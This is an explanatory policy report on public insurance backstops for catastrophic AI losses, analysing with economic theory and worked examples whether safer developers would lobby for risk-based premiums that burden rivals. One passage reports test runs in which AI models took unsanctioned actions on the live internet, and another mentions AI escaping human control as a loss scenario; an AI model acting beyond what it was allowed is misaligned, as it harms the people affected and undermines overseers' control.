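# Would AI developers with stronger safety practices back risk-based charges that fall harder on their rivals?

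## Public insurance for extreme AI losses and the ways to charge for it

Governments sometimes insure losses that private insurers will not. The United States does so for terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents, and Britain set up a scheme for terrorism in 1993. Some researchers want a similar *public backstop* for artificial intelligence, in which the government promises to pay AI losses above what developers and private insurers can cover. The government could charge every developer the same amount or charge each one according to the danger it poses. Charging by danger would cost some companies far more than others. Would developers with stronger safety practices lobby for it because their rivals would pay more, and who would lobby against it?

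### Why private insurance may run out

Insurers can profitably cover fires and car crashes because there are many of them, they happen mostly independently, and no single one is ruinous. Premiums from drivers who don't crash in a given year pay for those who do. AI losses may not follow this pattern. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models, so a flaw in one model could hurt thousands of businesses in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses" at once.

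Insurers have a standard set of nine criteria for deciding what they can insure, which the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's own think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. Generative AI failed three outright, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. One was the size of the largest possible loss. Another was information asymmetry, because customers know far more about their own AI systems than an insurer can find out. As a result, the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy insurance, and any customer may become careless once insured.

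Some AI losses are still insurable. Specialist insurers sell AI policies that pay up to $25 million or $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in late 2025. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers pool their incident data and agree on standards, though their lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, which may make the forecast more optimistic. For the most extreme cases, such as engineered pathogens or AI systems that escape human control, even they suggest government backstops and purpose-built arrangements, possibly including a mutual insurer that the developers would own together.

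Ordinary business insurers have been preparing to exclude AI losses. A standard clause excluding generative AI from general liability policies came into effect in January 2026, and more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. State regulators approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to bar any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's bare allegation might be enough to void the cover. Insurers may not use the exclusions they file for. AIG, for example, told regulators it had no current plans to use the clause. The filings also mostly concern businesses that use AI. The companies that build the models can buy some insurance, but nowhere near enough.

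Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its initial public offering on October 26, 2026. It warned that in the event of a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover the harm (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers may also lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The company's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" either (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance has already failed to fully cover a smaller loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

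Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over any they leave out. The passage is therefore poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence that Anthropic sees a gap in its insurance cover, but warning investors about that gap is not the same as asking the government to fill it.

### Why the threat of lawsuits falls short

If insurers can't pay for a catastrophe, the developer would have to, and it may not be able to either. The threat of a lawsuit only partly deters a company that could cause more damage than it could pay for. Economists and lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*.

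*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide and that of the coronavirus pandemic at about $16 trillion for the United States alone. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could cover a loss the size of NotPetya a dozen times over, but a loss on the scale of the pandemic would be more than 120 times its cash. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A court could also seize the company's other assets, but they would probably be worth much less after such a loss.

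Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. It saves society $5 billion on average, far more than it costs. But a developer that can lose at most $130 billion saves only $650 million on average, so it won't buy the precaution if liability is its only reason to act.

A charge paid in advance could fix this because the developer would pay while it still has money. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes this its main argument. The argument applies even to disasters so large that no government could compensate anyone afterward, though the charge would then work only as a tax on risk.

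### What a government would promise

A public backstop could take one of two forms. With *reinsurance*, a developer buys a policy from a private insurer, and the government insures that insurer against losses above some level. Britain's Pool Re, which dates from the IRA bombings in London in the early 1990s, works this way, as does the federal program that Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. With *direct indemnity*, the government promises the developer that it will pay any damages the developer owes beyond a certain amount. The American model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers declined to cover nuclear plants at any price the utilities could pay.

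The choice between reinsurance and direct indemnity affects how much each developer pays. Under reinsurance, the government charges insurers, who decide how to pass the cost on to developers. Even if the government carefully estimates each developer's risk, insurers could charge them all an average price. Under direct indemnity, the government charges the developer that creates the risk, which is why Trout preferred indemnity in the 2024 paper.

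Neither model would carry over easily to AI. CSIS points out that the nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, where an accident is hard to miss. A faulty AI model could cause scattered losses at thousands of companies in different industries, and someone would have to certify that these added up to one catastrophe. CSIS still recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses the private market can't absorb.

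### Four ways to charge

Suppose two developers could each cause a loss of $100 billion beyond what its private insurance covers. The chance of this in any year is 0.1% for the careful developer and 0.5% for the careless one. The government would then pay an average of $100 million a year for the first and $500 million for the second, or $600 million in all. Suppose also that the careful developer trains its models with twice as much computing power as the careless one.

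| Charge | Careful developer pays | Careless developer pays | Who carries the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | Taxpayers carry all $600 million |
| Flat | $300 million | $300 million | The careful developer overpays by $200 million |
| Scaled to computing power | $400 million | $200 million | The careful developer overpays by $300 million |
| Risk-based | $100 million | $500 million | Each developer covers its own expected losses |

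Charging nothing is close to the current arrangement. Trout argued in 2024 that no government can credibly promise not to intervene after a major disaster, so taxpayers already insure AI developers, in effect, without charging them.

A *flat premium* follows the same rule for every developer, whatever its safety practices. In its simplest form, everyone pays the same sum, and here the careful developer subsidizes its careless rival by $200 million a year. The rival also has less reason to improve. Suppose it could match the careful company's odds by spending $250 million a year, which would cut expected losses by $400 million. If the government then lowered the flat premium to match, the two companies would split the saving. The careless company would save only $200 million in premiums, less than it spent on safety, so it would be better off financially if it didn't improve.

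A charge scaled to revenue or computing power is still flat in the sense that safety practices don't change it. But it shifts the burden toward bigger companies and is much easier to administer than a charge based on a judgment about risk. The US government charged nuclear operators this way, multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout observed in the 2024 paper that such a fee can't have encouraged any precaution except building a smaller plant. Two years later, Trout took a more favorable view of crude pricing, because even a premium that ignores precautions makes activity more expensive and so discourages some of it. For AI, that would mean fewer or smaller training runs, with no reward for the safer ones.

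A *risk-based premium* rises with the loss that a developer is expected to impose on the scheme. One example is the AI Disaster Insurance Program proposed in the 2024 paper, which would charge a fee for each large training run. In this report, a *risk-differentiated obligation* is any duty, fee or liability, including a risk-based premium, that falls more heavily on more dangerous developers.

In the example, a risk-based premium costs the careless developer $400 million a year more than its rival. Whether that is worth a lobbying campaign depends on the size of the companies. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so $400 million is a little over two days of its revenue. If the possible loss were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the gap would be $4 billion, and competitors would probably take more notice.

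### Who the players are

Any public backstop would first cover frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest current capability. They don't all need it equally. Google and Microsoft already run captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Trout expects the largest companies to cover AI catastrophe this way if insurers withdraw, leaving smaller competitors exposed or paying exorbitant premiums. A company that can insure itself might not want public cover at any price.

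Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, as Meta did with Llama, so anyone can run and alter the models. A developer that keeps its parameters private can watch how people use the model and cut off access. Once the parameters are public, nobody can recall them, and a rating scheme might well treat that as extra risk.

Late entrants reach the frontier after others have built safety programs and track records. They may have plenty of money but less history to show an assessor. Most small startups would pay nothing unless they grew, because they would fall below the *coverage threshold*, the level of computing power, spending or revenue above which a scheme applies.

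A "safety-leading" developer can only mean one that a particular rating scheme would score as lower-risk than its competitors, and different schemes could rank different developers first. One scheme might grade developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on testing and limiting catastrophic risks. Another might count incidents. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Under an incident count, those results would worsen both companies' scores, while a developer whose models nobody had tested would have no incidents on record.

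Precautions can also make a company harder to rate. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases, together with public tests that had become too easy, left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk." Developers may not be able to assess the risk themselves. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned with its intentions "may decline."

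A careful developer can pose more risk than a less careful one if its model is more powerful. A developer with excellent safeguards and a very powerful model might have a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, for an expected cost of $1 billion. A less careful developer with a weaker model might have a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion loss, for an expected cost of $500 million. An accurate risk-based premium would be twice as high for the careful developer.

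### Evidence without a scheme

No government is known to run a public backstop for AI catastrophes with risk-based premiums. China may have come closest to public support for AI insurance. In March 2026 its government issued guidelines calling for a national risk reserve to support insurance for favored technologies, including AI, but the aim is to speed up adoption. Developers have therefore had no premium schedule to lobby over, and any claim about how they would lobby is an inference.

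Any answer has to rely on indirect evidence. Economic theory can show when a company gains from a cost that it must also bear, and companies in older industries have taken sides over rules that hurt their competitors more. The most direct evidence available is the public positions developers took on two California bills about frontier AI safety, SB 1047 and SB 53, and on federal proposals in 2026 for testing, liability and insurance. These positions are still limited evidence, because a company might support a duty to publish documents it already writes and yet oppose a charge of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its public letters also won't show whether it hoped to make the technology safer, to burden a rival, or both.

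## The theory of raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a cost that it also has to pay if the cost raises its competitors' expenses enough to push up the market price. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*. They developed the idea mainly for antitrust cases, to explain how large companies might put smaller ones at a disadvantage, and also applied it to companies that lobby for regulation.

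### From an exception to a theory

Aaron Director and Edward Levi of the University of Chicago Law School doubted that a monopolist could gain much by forcing restrictive contracts on its customers. Customers will want a lower price in return for accepting a restriction, so the monopolist pays for it. But in *Law and the Future*, Director and Levi (1956) allowed for a "special case" in which a restriction imposed greater costs on possible competitors and so might be worth its price. They thought this might explain the conduct of Standard Fashion, which sold dressmaking patterns through shops that agreed not to stock anyone else's. Shops may save money by carrying a wide variety of patterns, so a competitor with a smaller range would have had to pay more to win a shop over. Later economists explored the exception, which Director and Levi mentioned only briefly, as Hylton (2012) observes in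 *A Note on Director & Levi (1956)*.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out a general theory of how a company can gain by raising its competitors' costs. One of its examples comes from Oliver Williamson's 1968 study of American coal mining, where an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for every company. The dominant companies used more machinery and less labor than their smaller competitors, so the same wage increase hurt the smaller companies more.

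Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with *predatory pricing*, in which a company sells below cost to drive out its competitors and then raises its prices. Predatory pricing is risky because a large predator loses money faster than its smaller victim, and it earns the money back only if the victim leaves and nobody takes its place. A competitor whose costs rise cuts its output right away, so the other company can raise its price or sell more without waiting for anyone to go bankrupt. The strategy can also be cheap. For example, a mandatory product standard might shut out competitors while costing a company that already meets it almost nothing. Such measures are often hard to reverse, which makes the threat more believable.

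### When a company gains from a cost it also pays

Suppose one large company competes with several small ones that take the market price as given. At a price of $40, customers buy 60 units and the small companies supply 20 of them. The other 40 are the large company's *residual demand*, the amount customers still want after the small companies have sold all they want to at that price. At $50, customers buy only 50 units and the small companies supply 30, so the large company can sell 20. On a graph of price against the large company's sales, residual demand is a straight, downward-sloping line through these two points. If each unit costs the large company $20 to make, it earns the most profit, $800, by selling 40 units at $40.

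Now suppose a new rule adds $10 to the cost of every unit the small companies make. They supply less at any given price, which leaves more demand for the large company and moves its line up by $5. It can now sell its 40 units at $45.

Whether the firm gains depends on how much the rule raises its own costs. If they rise by $3 a unit, its margin grows from $20 to $22 and its profit from $800 to $880. If they rise by $7, its margin shrinks to $18 and its profit falls to $720. Adjusting its output could add about $2 to its profit in either case, too little to change whether it gains.

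Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, give the general condition. A company's profit is (p − AC) × x, where p is the price, AC is its average cost and x is the number of units it sells. A cost-raising measure pays if, at the output the company had already chosen,

Δp > ΔAC

In words, the price the company can get for that output has to rise by more than its own average cost. Meeting this condition guarantees a gain, but Scheffman and Higgins point out in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company that doesn't meet it might still gain at some other output.

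The size of the price increase depends on the competitors and the customers. In a simplified form of Salop and Scheffman's equation, it is

Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

where ΔMC is the increase in the competitors' marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. The letter s stands for how many more units the competitors supply when the price rises by $1, and d for how many fewer units customers buy. Both equal 1 in the example, so the price rises by half of the $10. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, d is zero and the price rises by the full $10. If they would all walk away at the slightest increase, the price can't rise and the large company gains nothing from its competitors' trouble.

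A company can therefore lose from a measure that costs its competitors more than it costs the company. In the example, the large company only breaks even when its own costs rise by $5 and its competitors' rise by $10. Likewise, paying a lower risk-based premium than its rivals wouldn't be enough for a safety-leading developer to benefit if customers resisted higher prices, or if they could switch to a developer that the scheme didn't cover.

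The example doesn't fit the frontier AI market exactly, because that market has several large companies instead of one dominant company with small competitors. But Salop and Scheffman show that even a company too small to influence the price can benefit when its rivals' costs rise, because the rise in costs pushes up the price at which it also sells.

### Why the kind of cost matters

The price depends on marginal costs, while the burden on each company depends on its average costs. In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) explain that a charge on every unit sold raises both kinds of cost, while a fixed charge, which stays the same however much a company sells, raises only the average. A competitor that pays a large fixed charge is poorer, but as long as it stays in business it has no direct reason to raise its prices or sell less.

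Fixed charges can still help a company if they reduce the number of its competitors. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that a company can benefit in this way even when its own fixed costs rise as much as its rivals'.

Suppose a company alone in its market would earn $36 billion before fixed costs, two companies would earn $16 billion each, and three would earn $9 billion each. These numbers follow the pattern of a standard textbook model of competition. With fixed costs of $10 billion per company, the market has room for two companies, which each keep $6 billion. One then persuades the government to adopt a rule that raises fixed costs to $16 billion for both. Its competitor would earn nothing by staying, so it leaves, and the survivor keeps $20 billion. The survivor would have earned more than before even if its own fixed costs had risen to $29 billion.

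The danger in this plan is that both companies earn nothing if the competitor stays. Hviid and Olczak reply that the competitor should infer that the first company intends to stay, since nobody would ask for higher fixed costs and then quit. A competitor with patient investors might stay anyway. The strategy therefore loses one of the main advantages of raising rivals' costs over predatory pricing, because it too depends on a rival leaving the market or never entering it.

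The premium that Trout proposed in 2024, a fee for each large training run, is close to a fixed cost. Once a developer has trained a model, the fee doesn't change the cost of answering another question. A higher fee for a rival would probably help a developer with stronger safety practices only if the rival then trained fewer or weaker models, or stopped developing frontier models. A premium charged on each sale would affect the rival's prices much more directly.

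### Regulation as the instrument

According to Hviid and Olczak, Oster's *The Strategic Use of Regulatory Investment by Industry Sub-Groups* (1982) first formalized the idea that companies might use regulation to raise their rivals' costs. Oster's example was the makers of brand-name drugs, who lobbied in the 1970s for rules that would put generic drugs at a disadvantage.

A rule can favor some companies even if it looks neutral. Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, describe two ways this happens. Under a *compliance asymmetry*, the same rule costs some companies more per unit, often because they are small and spread the expense over fewer units. Under an *enforcement asymmetry*, the government is stricter with some companies than with others. American environmental law, for example, set stricter standards for new plants than for old ones. A risk-based premium would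 go further than either, because it is designed to charge some companies more.

Rivals can lobby too. Salop and colleagues imagine politics as an auction in which a rule's supporters must pay more to get it than its opponents would pay to stop it. A rule therefore passes only if it raises the industry's combined profits. In the earlier example, when the rule costs the large company $3 a unit, that company's profit rises by $82. The small companies lose $102 in total, so they would outbid it. If complying cost the large company nothing, it would gain over $210 and the small companies would lose about $122, so the large company would win.

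Salop and colleagues say that their auction model leaves out how governments actually decide. Small companies may struggle to organize, and customers and voters have interests of their own. The model does show why one company's gain from a policy isn't enough to predict whether the policy will be adopted. If a risk-based premium would cost a wealthy rival more than it would earn the safety-leading developer, the rival has more reason than the developer to spend money on lobbying.

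A company that gains from a rule may still support it for other reasons. Salop and colleagues note that the same regulation can correct a market failure and also enrich some of the companies it covers. Their condition is more useful for ruling out a motive, because if a rule couldn't plausibly raise a company's profits at its rivals' expense, the company must support it for another reason.

### The danger of leading

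A company that finds a cheap way to meet a standard gives the regulator a reason to tighten it. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and it can discourage companies from improving. In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) weighs this effect against the gain from raising rivals' costs.

In Puller's model, a regulator announces an environmental standard, and companies invest in cheaper ways to meet it. The regulator can't bind itself to its original announcement, so it revises the standard after seeing what the companies have achieved. The companies then compete for customers, with costs that depend on the new standard and on their own inventions.

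A monopolist in this position invests nothing, because progress would only bring a tighter standard and it has no competitor to hurt. With a monopolist, the regulator in Puller's simulation achieves 83% of the possible benefit to society, compared with 98% if it could commit to a standard in advance. With two competing companies, it achieves 99% even without committing. Both companies invest because, if one held back, the other could pull ahead and prompt a tighter standard that would raise the first company's costs.

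This incentive depends on the company keeping its lead. If 60% of each company's progress spills over to the other, investment falls by three-quarters, and at 80% it stops. The oil company Unocal protected its lead with patents. In 1991 it gave California's air regulator research on cleaner gasoline without mentioning its pending patents, and the state adopted standards that overlapped with them. Courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed. An AI developer that published its safety techniques would find it harder to stay ahead.

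A bigger lead doesn't always strengthen the incentive. In Puller's model, when compliance is somewhat more expensive for one company, the other has almost no reason to improve further, because the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive. When the gap is wider, the leader invests heavily and the regulator tightens the standard enough to drive the laggard out. When it is wider still, the regulator imposes no standard. These results come from one set of equations, and Puller warns that they are sensitive to the assumptions.

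The regulator in Puller's model also sets a single standard for every firm. A risk-based premium would instead charge a safer developer less, but the government might later require all developers to take the precaution that earned the discount. The safer developer would then lose the discount and still have to pay for the precaution. Before backing such a scheme, it would have good reason to ask how often the government could change the ratings.

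### The skeptics and the replies

Brennan (2008), in *The Complement Market/Final Consumer Distinction*, calls the conduct of single firms the most controversial area of competition law, partly because a company can win a monopoly by offering lower prices or better products. Competition normally hurts competitors, so prosecutors who treated every injured rival as a victim would punish companies for succeeding.

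Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, tried to address this worry with a two-step test. A court should first ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs and, if it does, whether the company can now charge more than the competitive price. A company that has hurt its rivals but still can't raise its price hasn't harmed competition.

The economist Donald Boudreaux thought that companies would rarely succeed in raising rivals' costs by buying exclusive rights to supplies. If Tropicana tried to buy exclusive rights to the juiciest oranges, he argues in *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, growers would tell Minute Maid, which would make its own offer, and the bidding would continue until the growers had taken all the profit. Krattenmaker and Salop answered, among other things, that the would-be monopolist can often outbid its rival, because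 the customers who also lose from a monopoly are too scattered to help fund the rival's bids. They added that exclusion can be cheap, since a company might pay suppliers $50 a unit not to sell a $200 input to its rival. Boudreaux replied that the rival could offer $51.

This objection has less force when the instrument is a law, because a law binds even the companies that opposed it, whereas Tropicana needs the growers' consent. Rivals could still lobby to block a risk-based premium, or they could lower their own charge by becoming safer. Becoming safer is what the premium is meant to encourage, but it would also shrink the leader's advantage.

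The difficulty of telling exclusion from fair competition is harder to avoid. If the premium is accurate, a careless developer pays more because it exposes the public to larger losses, and its rivals gain partly because a subsidy ends. Bartel and Thomas accept a similar limit on their own argument. They write that calling safety regulation predatory in the strict sense would require showing that it fails a broad social cost-benefit test.

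Scheffman became one of the theory's more cautious judges. He began working on it in 1980 as an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, which suspected the big oil companies of squeezing independent gasoline sellers. The companies' documents were full of concern about the independents and hints about shutting them out. But the independents were gaining market share, largely because the big companies were selling them more gasoline. Looking back after about twenty years, Scheffman and Higgins judged the theory logically valid but found little convincing evidence that raising rivals' costs had done serious harm.

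They made an exception for companies that use the government to exclude competitors or raise their costs, and thought antitrust agencies should give this practice more attention. Even then, they wouldn't treat a rival's complaints as proof that competition had been harmed, since disadvantaged companies complain either way. Developers facing higher premiums would presumably complain too, even if the charge were fair.

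## What each premium design would do to competing developers

Whether a developer would benefit overall from paying a lower premium than its rivals depends on the size of the difference and on what the government charges for. A hypothetical example with two developers shows the arithmetic.

### A fee on every unit sold

Suppose two developers sell the same AI service. The price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs $20 to provide. Each developer chooses how much to sell based on what it expects the other to sell, which economists call *Cournot competition*. The government charges a premium of f₁ on each unit from the developer it rates as lower-risk (the "safer developer") and f₂ on each unit from the rival.

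If they sell q₁ and q₂ units, the safer developer's profit is

(100 − f₁ − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

where 100 is what remains of the 120 after the $20 cost. The developer expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens at

q₁ = (100 − f₁ − q₂) / 2

The rival follows the same rule. Solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (100 − 2f₁ + f₂) / 3

At this output, the developer's dollar margin per unit equals the number of units it sells, q₁, so its profit is q₁ squared. With no fees, each developer sells 33.3 units and earns $1,111. In a similar problem in Wesleyan University's *ECON 321, Assignment 4*, one company's unit cost doubles and its competitor's profit rises by almost a quarter.

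| Fee per unit (safer developer / rival) | Price | Safer developer's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $53.33 | $1,111 | $1,111 |
| Flat: $12 / $12 | $61.33 | $860 | $860 |
| Risk-based, small gap: $10 / $14 | $61.33 | $982 | $747 |
| Risk-based, large gap: $6 / $18 | $61.33 | $1,248 | $544 |

The safer developer prefers either risk-based premium to the flat one, and would do so whenever the average fee stayed the same and its own fee was below that average. But it prefers a risk-based premium to no fee at all only when the rival's fee is more than twice its own. According to the formula, each dollar added to its own fee reduces its sales by two-thirds of a unit, while each dollar added to the rival's fee increases them by one-third of a unit.

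The price is the same in all three schemes because it depends only on the average fee. *Emissions Trading with Profit-Neutral Permit Allocations* (Hepburn, Quah and Ritz, 2012) finds the same pattern for polluters that have to pay for their emissions. If precautions made the safer developer's service more expensive to run, that developer would earn less in every row, but its rival's fee would still have to be more than twice its own for it to gain.

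These results suggest that a safer developer has more reason to lobby over the formula than over whether to have a scheme. If a flat premium were already certain, switching to fees of $6 and $18 would gain the safer developer $388 and cost the rival $316, so the safer developer would outbid the rival in the political auction that Salop and colleagues imagined. If the alternative were no scheme, the same fees would gain the safer developer only $137 and cost the rival $567, so the rival would win. A safer developer might therefore stay quiet while a scheme looked unlikely and campaign for risk-based pricing once some charge seemed inevitable.

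The safer developer can outbid its rival in the first contest because spreading the fees apart raises the industry's total profit, from $1,721 under the flat premium to $1,793 with fees of $6 and $18. *Cost Variations in a Differentiated Good Oligopoly* (2023) credits Van Long and Soubeyran with the general result that industry profit rises with the spread of companies' costs when the average cost stays the same.

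A government could also reduce opposition by giving some of the money back. Most American emissions trading schemes, and the European Union's in its early years, gave polluters almost all of their permits for free. With fees of $10 and $14, the two developers together lose $493 of profit, but the government collects $696 because customers pay part of the premiums through the higher price. The government could compensate both developers with fixed payments and keep $203. But premiums are supposed to pay for disasters, so a scheme that returned most of them would need another source of money.

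In the 2024 paper, Trout suggested returning some of the revenue as funding for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more contributors. Riskier developers might benefit most, because they would have more risk left to reduce and so could lower their premiums further.

### More rivals, and rivals outside the scheme

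With n developers in the market, the safer developer's output becomes

q = (100 − n × its own fee + the sum of its rivals' fees) / (n + 1)

The safer developer is better off with the scheme than without it when its rivals' fees add up to more than n times its own, where n is the number of developers. Hepburn and colleagues find the same condition for a company that pollutes less than its competitors. With five developers, the four rivals must pay on average more than 1.25 times what the safer one pays. This condition is much easier to meet than the one with two developers, because four companies are cutting back instead of one.

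It is harder for the safer developer to benefit from the charges if the scheme doesn't cover some of its rivals, which might fall below the coverage threshold or operate from abroad. If two of the four rivals pay nothing, the other two must pay on average more than 2.5 times the safer developer's fee for it to benefit.

Suppose the safer developer pays $6 a unit and its four rivals pay $18. Its profit doubles, from $278 with no scheme to $560. If two rivals are exempt, its profit rises only to $312, while each exempt rival earns $560. With three exempt, the safer developer earns $215 and would be better off without the scheme.

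An exemption is therefore worth more than a good safety rating in this example. Rivals might put more effort into staying exempt than into changing how the scheme scores risk. A developer hoping to raise its rivals' costs would want the scheme to cover as many of them as possible.

### A fee for each training run

The developers in the example pay for every unit they sell. The training-run fee Trout proposed in 2024 would instead depend on *effective compute*, the number of calculations in the run multiplied by a government estimate of the algorithms' efficiency.

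Suppose the safer developer pays a lump sum of $300 and the rival pays $900. Because these are fixed costs, both still sell 33.3 units at $53.33. The safer developer's profit falls from $1,111 to $811, and the rival's falls to $211. The safer developer still prefers this to a flat fee, under which each would pay $600. But its only gain is the $300 it saves, which equals the rival's extra cost, because the rival's higher charge brings it no new customers.

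The safer developer can earn more than it did before the scheme only if its rival leaves the market. Alone, it would sell 50 units at $70 and earn $2,500 before the fee. It earned $1,111 before the scheme, so it gains if its own fee is less than $1,389.

Whether the rival would leave depends on both fees. Olczak (2005), in a working paper also called *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, works out the thresholds for two companies facing the same fixed cost. In this example, the thresholds are $625 and $1,111. If the fixed cost is below $625, both companies stay. Above $1,111, the market can't support both, but either could leave. Between those figures, both might stay or one might leave.

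A company that can sell first has an advantage in this middle range. If it puts 50 units on the market before its competitor has sold any, the competitor can earn at most $625, so it won't enter if the fee is higher than that.

Risk-based fees could determine which developer leaves the market, even if neither moves first. Suppose the safer developer pays less than $625 and its rival pays more than $1,111. The safer developer can cover its fee even if the rival floods the market, but the rival can't cover its own fee while both are selling. The rival would therefore leave, assuming it cares only about the profit from this product.

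A large technology company may not behave that way. It can pay a fee out of its other profits for years if it thinks frontier AI will be valuable later. A rival could also pay less by training a smaller model, or postpone its next training run and keep selling its current model. This might still help the safer developer, because customers may come to prefer its newer model, but the benefit would arrive more slowly than with a fee on each sale.

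### When size outweighs care

A careful developer can also impose a larger risk than its rival because more people use its models. An insurer's expected losses depend on both *care*, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, and *activity*, such as how many miles they drive. Trout (2025) uses this established distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

Suppose a rival sells 100 units, each with an expected loss of $2, for a total of $200. The safer developer has an expected loss of only $1 a unit but sells 300 units, so its total is $300. An accurate scheme would charge the safer developer 1.5 times as much.

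If the charge is per unit, the safer developer pays half its rival's rate and keeps a competitive advantage despite the larger bill. If these were the only two developers in the market, paying half the rival's rate would leave the safer developer exactly as well off as with no scheme.

If the charge is a lump sum, the safer developer might not want it to be based on risk. It would pay $300 under a lump sum that accurately reflected its risk, but only $250 if the government split the $500 total equally between the two companies. It would pay $375 if the government charged everyone the average rate of $1.25 a unit. The safer developer would therefore prefer risk-based pricing to a flat rate per unit, but prefer an equal lump sum to both, unless the risk-based lump sum drove the rival out.

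Trout notes that insurers often find it harder to assess how careful a company is than how much activity it engages in. A government that could count a model's users but couldn't judge its safeguards would probably base the charge mostly on size. A large developer with excellent precautions would then have good reason to oppose the charge, even if it supported risk-based pricing in principle.

### What the cover itself is worth

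So far we have treated the premium only as a cost, but a developer would also get insurance in return. That insurance is worth more to a company that has more to lose.

In 2025, Trout considered which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that private insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Anthropic has since built up $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz, so it now has much more to protect.

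Even so, the cover might be worth far less to such a company than an accurate premium would cost. Suppose a developer with $131 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, and the government pays for everything above $50 billion. The cover protects $81 billion of the developer's money, so it saves the developer an average of $81 million a year. The government's expected cost is $950 million a year, almost twelve times as much. If the cover started at $131 billion, it wouldn't save any of the developer's cash.

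This calculation leaves out the value of the business itself, which its owners also want to keep. Trout also argues that companies benefit from swapping a large, uncertain cost for a steady, predictable one. But a developer that is judgment-proof against the largest losses has little reason to pay the full price of insuring against them, which is why both the 2024 and 2025 papers favor compulsory cover. A voluntary scheme would also be a poor way to raise rivals' costs, because the rivals could decline to join.

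Suppose the cover saves each developer in the original two-developer example $3 a unit in expected legal costs. Adding it has the same effect as cutting both fees by $3.

| Scheme | Safer developer's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $1,111 | $1,111 |
| Free cover | $1,179 | $1,179 |
| Flat premium of $12 | $920 | $920 |
| Risk-based premiums of $10 and $14 | $1,045 | $803 |
| Risk-based premiums of $6 and $18 | $1,320 | $592 |

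The rival likes free cover best and risk-based cover least. The safer developer also likes free cover best if the alternatives are a flat premium and risk-based fees of $10 for itself and $14 for the rival. The two companies could then lobby together for the government to insure them at taxpayers' expense, whatever they thought of each other's safety practices. The safer developer prefers risk-based cover to free cover only if the rival's fee is more than twice its own, which is the same condition as before because both options include the same cover.

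Free cover could also hurt the safer developer. A more dangerous rival is more likely to need the insurance, so free cover probably saves it more. If the cover saved the safer developer $2 a unit and its rival $6, the rival could expand so much that the safer developer's profit fell to $1,067, less than with no scheme. A developer in this position might oppose free cover even though it would be covered too.

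### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that developers compete by choosing how much to sell. This seems reasonable while computing power is scarce, because a developer with no spare capacity can't take all of its rival's customers by cutting its price. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the market for computing power as "intensely competitive" and that the company books capacity through deals lasting from one to 20 years.

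If capacity were plentiful and the developers competed on price, then with no fee or a flat fee they would undercut each other until neither made a profit. If the safer developer instead paid a $10 fee and its rival paid $14, the safer developer could charge just under its rival's cost of $34, sell about 86 units and earn about $344. It would then be worth the safer developer's while to lobby for even a small difference in premiums.

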